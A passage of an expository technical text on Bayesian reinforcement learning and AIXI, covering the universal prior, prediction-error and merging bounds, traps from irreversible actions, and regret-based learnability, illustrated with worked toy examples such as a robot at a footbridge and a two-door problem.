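# Bayesian and universal-prior learning in unknown environments, and the problem of unsafe actions

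## How does a Bayesian agent act in an unknown environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a program or robot, can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent takes actions, observes what follows, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. It does not know beforehand how its environment works. A Bayesian agent therefore considers many hypotheses about its environment at once. It gives each a degree of belief, revises these beliefs as evidence arrives, and chooses the actions that would bring the most reward on average, given those beliefs. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses include every environment that a computer could simulate.

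A Bayesian agent in an unknown environment has to act from the first step, before it has any evidence about which actions are harmless. In many textbook problems this does little harm, because the agent can make up for any error later. In other settings an error can be permanent. A robot destroyed by driving off a cliff, for example, cannot use what it learned from the mistake. We therefore need to ask both how much a Bayesian agent eventually learns and whether anything keeps it from permanent damage in the meantime. Answering either question requires a precise account of what the agent does.

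### The interaction loop

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | h) of taking action a after history h. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of percept e, given the history h and the action a just taken. The environment the agent is actually in is written μ.

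Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), sets out this framework in full and illustrates it with a robot. The robot's actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every possible course of events. For two steps it is the product

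π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

and longer histories add further factors in the same alternation. The agent has control over the π factors only. The model also keeps agent and environment strictly apart: the environment affects the agent through percepts and in no other way. For a chess program that is accurate. For a robot whose computer can get wet it is a simplification, as Leike concedes.

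Most work on reinforcement learning uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation is then a "state" that contains everything relevant about the past. Much of ordinary life does not fit this model. In Leike's example, a shopper at the supermarket cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them. Letting the environment depend on the whole history removes this restriction, because the history includes everything the agent has perceived. It also removes the need for the environment to reset, as a video game does when the player loses.

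This generality makes learning harder. The usual algorithms for Markov decision processes learn by returning to each state many times. A history keeps growing, so the agent never encounters the same one twice and cannot tabulate what happened last time. To learn from the past, it needs hypotheses about how different histories resemble one another.

The agent also needs a way to compare reward now with reward later. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes each further step of delay shrink a reward's weight by the same proportion. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is

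V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …)

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same normalisation. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ keeps every value between 0 and 1. A policy that earns reward 0.5 at every step has value 0.5 for any γ.

Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon, the number of steps beyond which the remaining rewards carry at most a chosen small share ε of the total weight. With geometric discounting, this is the smallest H for which γ^H ≤ ε. For ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 44 steps if γ is 0.9 and 459 steps if γ is 0.99. An agent that plans only that far ahead misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε. If the weights instead fall off as a power of time, the effective horizon grows roughly in proportion to the agent's age.

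### Hypotheses, beliefs and the mixture

The agent starts with a hypothesis class M, a finite or countably infinite set of environments. Countable means that one could write the members in a list, even if the list never ends. Each environment ν in the class receives a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, and the weights sum to at most 1. After history h the weight has become w(ν | h), the posterior. The average of all the hypotheses, weighted by current belief, is the mixture ξ:

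ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all ν in M

This is the probability that the agent itself assigns to the next percept. When percept e arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), write Bayes' rule as a loop that a computer can run. At every step, the agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the percept, divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Hypotheses that predicted the percept better than the mixture gain weight, those that predicted it worse lose weight, and any that gave it probability zero are ruled out permanently. The agent's policy does not appear in the rule because the agent's choices have the same probability under every hypothesis and cancel out, so only the environment's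 responses count as evidence.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest value in the mixture. Since expected values average in the same way as probabilities,

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h), summed over all ν in M

and the agent is looking for the single policy whose value, averaged over its beliefs, is highest. It can find the first action of that policy by working backwards through a tree of possible futures. Write V(h) for the best value attainable in the mixture after history h. Then

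V(h) = the maximum over actions a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · ((1 − γ)·r + γ·V(h, a, e)), summed over percepts e

where r is the reward contained in e. The term V(h, a, e) already uses the beliefs the agent would hold after seeing e. The plan therefore takes account of future learning, and the agent needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, make the same point about AIXI: it explores when it expects the information to raise its later reward, and it stops once it is certain enough.

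### An update by hand

Suppose a robot stands beside a footbridge and considers only two hypotheses, that the bridge is sound (prior weight 0.8) and that it is rotten (0.2). The numbers are invented, but the general case uses the same kind of calculation. The robot earns reward 0.5 for each step it works on the near bank. If it crosses, it earns 1 at every step from then on if the bridge is sound, but falls into the river and earns 0 forever if the bridge is rotten. It can also spend a step tapping the planks, which earns 0 and produces a creak with probability 0.2 if the bridge is sound and 0.9 if it is rotten.

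Suppose the robot taps and hears a creak. Under the mixture, the probability of a creak was 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of a creak | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 0.47 |
| Rotten | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53 |

Before the tap, crossing had an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, above the 0.5 from staying. After the creak, the expected value of crossing is 0.47, so staying is better. If there had been no creak, the weight of "sound" would have risen to 0.64 / 0.66, or about 0.97.

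Whether the robot should tap first depends on its patience. If it taps once, then crosses after silence and stays after a creak, the expected value is γ × (0.66 × 0.97 + 0.34 × 0.5), or about 0.81γ. For γ = 0.99, this is 0.802, slightly more than the 0.8 from crossing immediately, so crossing without tapping cannot be optimal. For γ = 0.9, it is 0.729. Tapping again after a creak, then crossing after silence and staying after a second creak, improves on this, but the best plan that begins with a tap is still worth only about 0.758, less than 0.8. So the Bayes-optimal action for the impatient robot is to cross the untested bridge immediately, with a 20% chance of ending up in the river.

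The calculation is correct. The Bayes-optimal policy does not treat permanent losses differently from other losses. It weights the low value by its probability, and a large enough gain under the other hypotheses outweighs it. Somebody who knew whether the bridge was safe would cross if it was and stay if it wasn't, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The Bayesian robot has to follow the same policy in both cases until the evidence separates them. In general, the best value in the mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the best values in the separate environments (Leike).

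### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

A person can choose the weights for two hypotheses by judgement, but weighting infinitely many requires a rule. The rule behind AIXI favours simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on some fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Theorists extend the measure to environments by arranging them in a numbered list and taking the complexity of each environment's number.

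Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, supplies the weights:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 100 bits to describe starts with about a million times the weight of one that takes 120. The prior is called universal because it gives positive weight to every computable environment. We can equivalently define it by the probability that a universal machine fed random bits responds to the agent's actions with a given sequence of percepts. Random bits are more likely to produce any given short program than a given long one, so simple regularities are more probable. The weights depend on which universal machine is used, and this seriously affects the agent's choice of actions.

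The list includes more than the computable environments. It contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if the program cannot compute how close its estimates are. Some of these environments may stop returning percepts. The wider class is convenient because a program can list all its members, which is impossible for the computable environments alone.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent with the universal prior. According to Genewein and colleagues, this means that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under that prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Authors commonly treat AIXI as the standard for general learners, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because its hypothesis class is arguably the most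 general. The paper adds that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its universal prior is bad.

Nobody can build AIXI. Even its prior is incomputable, because being sure that no shorter program prints a given string requires knowing which shorter programs ever halt, and no general procedure can determine that. A computer can approximate the mixture from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it cannot determine how large the remaining error is.

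*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how incomputable AIXI is. An agent is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses at its action that eventually settles on the right answer, even if no one can tell when it has settled. AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not limit computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly equal value, and such a tie is hard to detect, even though either action would do. Second, the original definition of value counts only futures in which percepts never stop coming. Leike and Hutter replaced that definition with the step-by-step one used above and required only an action whose value is within ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable.

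This is still far from practical. Aslanides and colleagues worked with small grid worlds and found that even a 6 by 6 grid with two kinds of tile gives 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, possible environments, which is too many to store as an explicit list of hypotheses.

Theorists study AIXI, according to Leike, because ignoring the limits on computation isolates the problems that computation cannot solve. Unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, since a program could search the whole game, but an agent in an unknown environment would still have to act to get the information it lacks. Leike treats AIXI as an abstract description of a very capable learner, not a plan for building one, and notes that neural networks easily outperform the programmed approximations to it. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence, and they too admit that the theory has not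 been the main driver of modern AI.

That defence gives us more reason to draw lessons about real systems from AIXI's failures than from its successes. If AIXI fails at something, the cause cannot be a lack of computing power, so faster machines alone will not solve the problem. A proof that AIXI succeeds may rely on a property that real systems lack. However, a failure can also depend on AIXI's extremely broad hypothesis class, and an agent with good reason to consider fewer possibilities may avoid it.

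### Realizability, traps and ergodic environments

Nearly every guarantee for Bayesian agents depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment μ belongs to the hypothesis class M and so has a prior weight w(μ) greater than zero. Under this assumption, the mixture gives each sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times its true probability, whatever the agent does. This bound holds even if w(μ) is very small, and it implies that the agent's predictions about the results of the actions it actually takes become accurate.

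The strength of the assumption depends on the class. For the robot at the footbridge it is very strong, since the bridge might be both sound and slippery. For AIXI it looks mild. Leike points out that current theories in physics are computable, and that a physical system of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so there is no evidence that our world lies outside the class. Genewein and colleagues note one exception: AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. What happens when realizability fails is a separate problem, which matters in practice for any agent with a smaller class.

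Realizability does not make learning safe, because the environment may contain traps. A trap is a situation, reached by some action, from which the agent can never recover the long-term value it has lost. The robot at the foot of the cliff is in a trap because no policy it could follow from there would regain the rewards that were available at the top.

The standard way to exclude traps is to assume that the environment is ergodic. For environments with states, Leike defines this to mean that under any policy the expected number of steps from any state to any other is finite. A weaker condition, called weakly communicating, asks only that for any two states some policy leads from the one to the other in a finite expected number of steps. The everyday example is an arcade game that restarts whenever the player loses, so that no blunder costs more than the current round. (A player who never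 leaves the first screen never sees the last one, so the game is really an example of the weaker condition, but that is enough for recovering from mistakes.)

Leike quotes a typical bound for ergodic Markov decision processes on the total reward that the learner loses compared with the best policy. The bound is proportional to the environment's diameter, roughly the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. If one state is a trap with no way out, the diameter is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

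Leike also observes that the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time could learn about bad states only by visiting them, but that some mistakes must be avoided without any training examples. In principle, a Bayesian agent can avoid such mistakes. The robot that hears a creak has never fallen into the river, but it has reason to stay on the bank because the "rotten" hypothesis links creaking planks to a collapse. The agent can do this only if the class contains a hypothesis that links some harmless observation to the harm, and if it makes that observation before taking the dangerous action. The robot with γ = 0.9 has the same beliefs but fails the second condition, because it crosses without tapping.

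## What can the agent learn from its own experience?

Realizability makes the agent's predictions about its own actions accurate in the long run and bounds its total prediction error. The bound holds for every policy, even in environments full of traps. But the agent may never find out whether an action it has avoided is harmless or ruinous.

### A limit on total prediction error

The limit follows from the fact that the mixture ξ gives every sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times its true probability. Suppose first that the environment and the policy are both deterministic, so that only one sequence of percepts e₁, e₂, … can occur. Its true probability is 1, so its probability under the mixture can never fall below w(μ), however long it grows. Leaving the actions out of the notation, we can write this as

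ξ(e₁) · ξ(e₂ | e₁) · ξ(e₃ | e₁e₂) · … ≥ w(μ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the terms −ln ξ(eₜ | …) add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)). Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, the agent's predictions also fall short of certainty by at most ln(1/w(μ)) in total. Hutter (2007) gives this proof in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. If the environment has a complexity of 100 bits and the agent uses the universal prior, this total is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, over an infinite future.

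We can also count the agent's mistakes if it always guesses the percept that is most probable under the mixture. When the guess is wrong, the percept that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole sequence at least halves. That probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−100), so the agent makes at most 100 mistakes. Leike gives this argument for any prior weight.

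In a random environment, even someone who knows μ makes mistakes. The useful measure is then the gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d = Σ μ(e | h, a) · ln( μ(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a) ), summed over percepts e

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The divergences of the separate steps add up, in expectation, to the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole history:

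E[d₁ + … + dₙ] = E[ ln( μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) / ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

The inequality holds because the ratio is never larger than 1/w(μ). The policy's probabilities cancel, as they do in Bayes' rule. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound holds over an unlimited number of steps. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, trace the result to Solomonoff's 1978 work. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists several other measures of error that obey the same bound. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that for some classes and weights the resulting limits on prediction mistakes cannot be improved.

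Because the total error is finite, large errors become rare. The probability that d exceeds ε on more than ln(1/w(μ)) / (εδ) steps is at most δ. For example, if the true environment starts with a weight of 1/1000, the error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.01 on more than about 13,800 steps. The bound does not limit how late these steps can occur.

Bad luck can also push the total above its expected limit. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses, a fair coin and a source that always produces heads. Suppose the coin is fair but the first several flips are all heads. With each head, the mixture gives more weight to the always-heads hypothesis, so its error grows, and the total grows with the square of the length of the run. Such runs are rare, since the probability of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand.

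For pure prediction, these bounds also limit how much a forecaster loses by not knowing μ. Hutter considers a forecaster who loses between 0 and 1 on each forecast. The square root of this forecaster's total expected loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w(μ))) greater than the square root of the total expected loss of one who knows μ. For example, if the prior weight w(μ) is 1/1000 and the forecaster who knows μ has an expected loss of 10,000, the other has an expected loss of at most about 10,760. This loss bound does not carry over to an agent that acts, although the bound on prediction error does. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained no matter what the forecast was, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. An agent that acts sees only what follows from the action it chose, and that action may change everything that comes later.

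### Merging of opinions

To plan, the agent needs more than accurate predictions of the next percept, because the value of a policy depends on the whole future. A theorem from statistics covers predictions of the whole future. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, credits Bruno de Finetti (1937) with the idea that forecasters come to agree as they gather information, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) with the first general theorem.

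Blackwell and Dubins compared two probability distributions P and Q over infinite sequences, where any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P (a condition called absolute continuity). If P generates the sequence and both distributions are updated on it, then with probability 1 the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero. This includes events that depend on the entire infinite future. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black. If it is true, a Bayesian agent with the true distribution in its class becomes ever more certain of it, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

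Here P is the true environment combined with the agent's policy, and Q is the mixture combined with the same policy. Realizability guarantees absolute continuity, because the mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3, and a forecaster starts by spreading belief evenly over all biases between 0 and 1. The forecasts for the next toss approach 1/3. But after any number of tosses, the forecaster still gives probability zero to the claim that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/3, when the true probability of that claim is 1. An agent with a countable class of hypotheses avoids this problem if it gives the true hypothesis positive prior weight.

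*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) objects that, on its usual Bayesian reading, the theorem shows only that one forecaster is confident the two sets of forecasts will converge, and does not establish whether they will. For our agent, the theorem does bear on actual convergence, because we assume realizability, meaning that one of the distributions being compared is the true one. The result therefore depends on that assumption.

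Merging makes the agent's estimates of value accurate. A policy's value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1. If two distributions differ by at most 0.01 on every event, the values they imply also differ by at most 0.01. Leike concludes that, for any policy π that the agent follows,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. This is on-policy value convergence: the agent learns how much reward its own policy will bring. Leike stresses that the policy need not be good. Another policy may earn much more in the true environment, but if the mixture gives it a lower value, the agent has no reason to follow it and does not collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

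*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) shows that each hypothesis either merges with the truth or loses its weight in the limit. The surviving hypotheses therefore agree about the consequences of the agent's own policy, but they can still disagree about those of any other policy. The paper also shows that predictions can converge for a second policy if the agent's own policy keeps giving each action at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the second policy gives it. This condition fails if the second policy takes an action that the agent never takes.

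### How far can belief in the truth fall?

The agent may see misleading evidence, so the weight of the true environment can go down as well as up. There is a limit to how far it is likely to fall. Let W = 1/w(μ | h), which rises when belief in the truth falls. Bayes' rule multiplies w(μ | h) by μ(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), so it multiplies W by the inverse of that ratio. The expected value of W after the next percept is

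Σ μ(e | h, a) · W · ξ(e | h, a) / μ(e | h, a) = W · Σ ξ(e | h, a) ≤ W

where both sums run over the percepts that are possible in the true environment. If the mixture gives positive probability only to those percepts, the last sum is 1 and W stays the same on average. Probability theorists call such a quantity a martingale. If the mixture also allows for percepts that cannot really occur, W falls on average and is a supermartingale.

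The robot at the footbridge gave a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the bridge was rotten. If the bridge is rotten, W starts at 5. With probability 0.9 the planks creak and W drops to 1.89. With probability 0.1 they stay silent and W jumps to 33, because the weight of the true hypothesis has fallen to 0.03. The average is 0.9 × 1.89 + 0.1 × 33, which is 5 again.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Suppose somebody buys it at the start and sells it if the price ever reaches c times what they paid. Since the price never goes below zero, the expected return is at least c times the probability of a sale. It cannot exceed the original price, so the probability of a sale is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality, and for the agent it means that

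the probability that w(μ | h) ever falls to w(μ)/c or below is at most 1/c

For c = 100, the true environment's posterior weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior value. If it starts at 0.2, it stays above 0.002 forever with probability at least 99%. The bound holds for any policy because the calculation works whichever action the agent takes. Theorems about safe behaviour use it to show that, with high probability, the true environment stays among the hypotheses a cautious agent takes seriously.

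The guarantee is relative to the prior, so it is of little practical use when the truth's prior weight is tiny. That weight may also fall and never recover. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses in which the first percept is certain under the false one but has probability δ under the true one. After that, both hypotheses make identical predictions. If δ and the prior weight of the truth are both 0.01, there is a 1% chance that the first percept lowers this weight to about 0.0001, where it stays forever. The weight of the truth does go to 1 when observations are independent and come from a fixed source, and the hypotheses all predict different distributions, but this is not guaranteed when an agent's actions determine what it observes.

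### The action that the agent never tries

Suppose an agent is certain that a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Another action, which it has never tried, cannot be undone. The untried action gives a reward of 1 at every step forever if it is harmless, and 0 forever if it is a trap. The agent is uncertain only about which of these is true.

Each option gives a constant reward, so discounting doesn't affect the comparison. The familiar action has value 0.5, and the value of the untried one is the probability the agent assigns to its being harmless.

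| Belief that the action is harmless | Decision | Reward per step if it is harmless | Reward per step if it is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never try it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | Try it at once | 1 | 0 |
| Certain knowledge of the truth | Try it only if harmless | 1 | 0.5 |

With a belief of 0.4, the agent stays with the familiar action and receives 1/2. Both hypotheses gave this percept probability 1, so the new belief is 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the belief stays at 0.4. All the guarantees still hold, since the agent never makes a prediction error, knows the value of its own policy exactly, and never loses any belief in the truth. But if the unfamiliar action is harmless, the agent misses half of the available reward forever.

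With a belief of 0.6 that the untried action is safe, the agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step from taking it and 0.5 from waiting, which would teach it nothing. It therefore takes the action immediately and accepts a 40% chance of ruin. If the action is a trap, the agent finds out after one step. The mixture assigned that outcome a probability of 0.4, so the prediction error is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, exactly the total the error bound allows. The bound limits the agent's prediction error, but a single error within that limit can still ruin the agent.

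The outcome with belief 0.4 depends on the action being irrevocable. If the agent could go back after one bad step, trying the action would have a value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × γ × 0.5, which exceeds 0.5 whenever γ is above 1/3. Any reasonably patient agent would then try the action and learn its result. But an agent with a low enough belief would refuse even a reversible trial. For γ = 0.9, this happens when the belief is below about 0.09.

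Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the same limit for AIXI. It learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, and they construct priors that exploit this limit. An agent could be made to explore more than its expected reward justifies, but in this example it could settle the question only by taking the risk.

The agent can tell from its own beliefs where it is ignorant. Lattimore and colleagues use the expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the next percept to change its beliefs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true prediction error never exceeds the expected information gain divided by δ · w(μ). This also holds for actions the agent is only considering, since the argument needs only the bound on the weight of the truth. In our example, the expected gain is zero for the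 familiar action. For the untried action it is 0.67, and it is still 0.67 after a million steps. An agent could use this number as a warning, but a Bayes-optimal agent values information only for the reward it expects the information to bring. Computing the error bound also requires knowing w(μ), which is usually unknown.

### When safe observations are informative

The relative weight of two hypotheses changes only when they give different probabilities to a percept that follows an action the agent has taken. If they disagree only about an untried action, each repetition of the familiar action multiplies both weights by the same number. A million uneventful steps should therefore make the untried action seem less dangerous only if such steps are more likely in worlds where that action is harmless than in worlds where it is dangerous.

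Bengio and colleagues describe a practical case in which a signal shows whether harm has occurred under one hypothesis, and whether harm has been recorded under another. As long as the recording system works, both hypotheses predict the same data. Their relative weight therefore stays what it was in the prior, and the agent cannot learn which is right even from perfectly accurate records.

An agent can learn about a dangerous action from safe ones if, under its hypotheses, the outcomes of both depend on the same unknown fact. Someone who has fallen off a chair has evidence about falling off a roof, because any sensible hypothesis about falling covers both.

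To add such a link to the example, suppose the agent can see a light while it takes the familiar action. At each step, the light is on with probability 0.6 if the untried action is harmless and 0.5 if it is a trap. One observation is weak evidence, but the agent can collect many without risk. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.6 on "trap" and tries the action only if that weight falls to 0.006. If the action is a trap, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever trying it, by Ville's inequality. If the action is harmless, the agent reaches the threshold after roughly 280 steps on average. Without the light, the weight would stay at 0.6 and the agent would never try the action.

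That threshold is an extra rule that doesn't follow from maximizing expected reward. Watching the light, like tapping the planks of the footbridge, is worthwhile for a Bayes-optimal agent only if the agent is patient enough. A very patient agent will watch for a long time even if it starts at 0.6, because nearly complete information would raise its value from 0.6 to almost 0.8.

Bengio and colleagues tested a richer version of shared structure in a simulation called the exploding bandit. The agent chooses among ten arms, each with ten known features that are either present or absent. An unknown list determines which features add to the reward, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists. A reward above a threshold makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. Each pull gives evidence about the list, and therefore about arms the agent has never pulled. Gathering this evidence carries some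 risk, because random noise can push the reward of even a modest arm over the threshold.

The agent has to get this shared structure from its hypothesis class and its prior. A universal class contains the hypothesis that one rule governs all actions, but it also contains hypotheses that add an exception for the one action the agent has not tried. A hypothesis whose exception takes ten extra bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the simple rule's weight. This ratio does not change as long as the agent avoids the action and both hypotheses predict everything else equally well. The agent's confidence that the untried action will follow the rule then comes from the prior's preference for simplicity, however much data the agent has collected.

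## Can any learner do well everywhere if some mistakes are permanent?

A Bayesian agent that relies on its prior to judge an untried action will sometimes be wrong. To find out whether a cleverer learner could avoid such errors, we need a standard that applies to every learner. Learning theorists use regret for this.

### Regret and learnable classes

The regret of policy π in environment ν is the value that π loses compared with the best policy for ν, counted from the first step:

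Reg(π, ν, γ) = V*(ν) − V(π, ν)

Here V*(ν) is the highest value that any policy attains in ν, and both terms use the discount factor γ. Values lie between 0 and 1, so regret does too. Regret compares the learner with an agent that knew ν from the start, so a disaster that even this agent could not have prevented lowers both terms and does not count as regret.

A temporary mistake matters less the more patient the learner is. Suppose a reward of 1 per step is available from the beginning, but the learner earns nothing for its first 100 steps and 1 per step after that. Its regret is 1 − γ^100, which is about 0.63 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999.

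A class M is learnable if there is one family of policies, with a policy π_γ for each discount factor, such that

Reg(π_γ, ν, γ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every ν in M

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives this definition in terms of losses instead of rewards. The policy can depend on γ, so a designer can plan longer exploration for a more patient learner, but it cannot depend on ν, which the learner does not know. Regret can also shrink much more slowly in some environments than in others. A class with only one environment is always learnable, because the learner can follow the best policy for that environment.

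Regret includes everything lost since the first step. Asymptotic optimality, a weaker standard, depends only on what the agent can still attain from its current situation, so even an agent in a trap can meet it.

### Two doors

Suppose a learner's first action is to choose between door A and door B. In environment 1, door A leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and door B to a reward of 0 forever. Environment 2 is the same with the doors swapped. The learner sees nothing beforehand that would tell it which environment it is in.

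Any learner chooses door A with some probability q, which is the same in both environments because it has not observed anything yet. In environment 1 the learner has value q and the best policy has value 1, so the regret is 1 − q. In environment 2 the regret is q. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The calculation does not depend on the discount factor or on computing power, so neither more patience nor more computation helps. A learner that tosses a fair coin has regret 1/2 in both environments, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret.

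Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a nearly identical example, in which one action earns a reward of 1 for as long as the agent repeats it and the other leads to a state with reward 0 forever. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the two destinations Heaven and Hell.

A class that contains both door environments is unlearnable whatever else it contains, since adding members never makes the task easier. Both environments have very short programs, so AIXI's class contains them. So no agent, including AIXI, has vanishing regret in every computable environment. AIXI might still do well in our world, but proving it would require some fact about our world or the prior.

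A prior can reduce the average loss. If the learner gives probability p to environment 1, its expected regret is

p · (1 − q) + (1 − p) · q

The expected loss is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. The learner should take door A if p is above 1/2 and door B if it is below. Its expected loss is then min(p, 1 − p), however patient it is. With p = 0.99 the expected loss is only 0.01, but the learner takes door A and loses everything if door B is the good one.

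### Looking before choosing

We can add a third action, looking, which earns 0 for one step and shows the learner which door is good. A learner that looks and then takes the good door has value γ in both environments.

| Strategy | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take door A | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Take door B | 1 | 0 | p |
| Look, then choose | 1 − γ | 1 − γ | 1 − γ |

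The regret from looking vanishes as γ approaches 1, so this class is learnable even though both of its environments contain a trap. The original class was unlearnable because the learner had to commit before it could find out where the trap was.

The look need not be perfectly reliable. Suppose each look points to the good door with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A learner with γ = 0.999 could look 41 times and follow the majority. The majority is wrong with probability below 0.001, and the delay adds about 0.04 to the regret, so the total regret is at most about 0.041 in either environment. The footbridge is another class of this kind, since a patient robot can keep tapping the planks.

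But the look must be safe. If looking carries a 1% chance of ruin, no learner can bring its regret below 0.01 in both environments. The class is then unlearnable in the strict sense, even though a learner can do nearly as well as in the safe version. Because learnability is a yes-or-no property, it does not distinguish this mild case from the original two doors.

It also concerns only the limit as γ approaches 1. For a fixed γ, the Bayes-optimal policy looks only if 1 − γ is less than min(p, 1 − p), so an impatient agent may act without looking, as the robot with γ = 0.9 acted without tapping.

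Many classes without traps are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of bandits, environments such as a row of slot machines in which each observation depends only on the action just taken. The learner mostly repeats the action that has done best on average and tries the others less and less often. A broader example is any class of environments with finitely many hidden states in which some policy leads from each state to every other with probability 1. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no short series of mistakes does too much harm in any of its environments. The two-door example with a look violates this condition but is still learnable, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

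*Performance guarantees* and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both state that a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is. To see why, we can list the environments and consider the first n. Some learner has regret below 1/n in all of these once γ is close enough to 1. As γ increases, we use that learner until γ is large enough for the learner that handles the first n + 1. Every environment is eventually covered, and from then on the bound on its regret shrinks toward zero. So if a countable class is unlearnable, some finite subset of it is already unlearnable, as the two doors are in AIXI's class.

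### The Bayes-optimal policy learns whatever is learnable

If a class is learnable, one might still need an ingenious algorithm to learn it. The Bayes-optimal policy turns out to be enough. Define the Bayesian regret of a policy as its regret averaged over the hypotheses:

BR(π) = Σ w(ν) · Reg(π, ν, γ), summed over all ν in M

Suppose some family of policies learns the class. Then its Bayesian regret goes to zero as well. Only finitely many hypotheses are needed to account for all but a tiny share of the prior weight, the regret in each of these vanishes, and the rest can contribute no more than that tiny share. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret of all policies, so its Bayesian regret also goes to zero. No term in the sum is negative, which gives

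w(ν) · Reg(π, ν, γ) ≤ BR(π)

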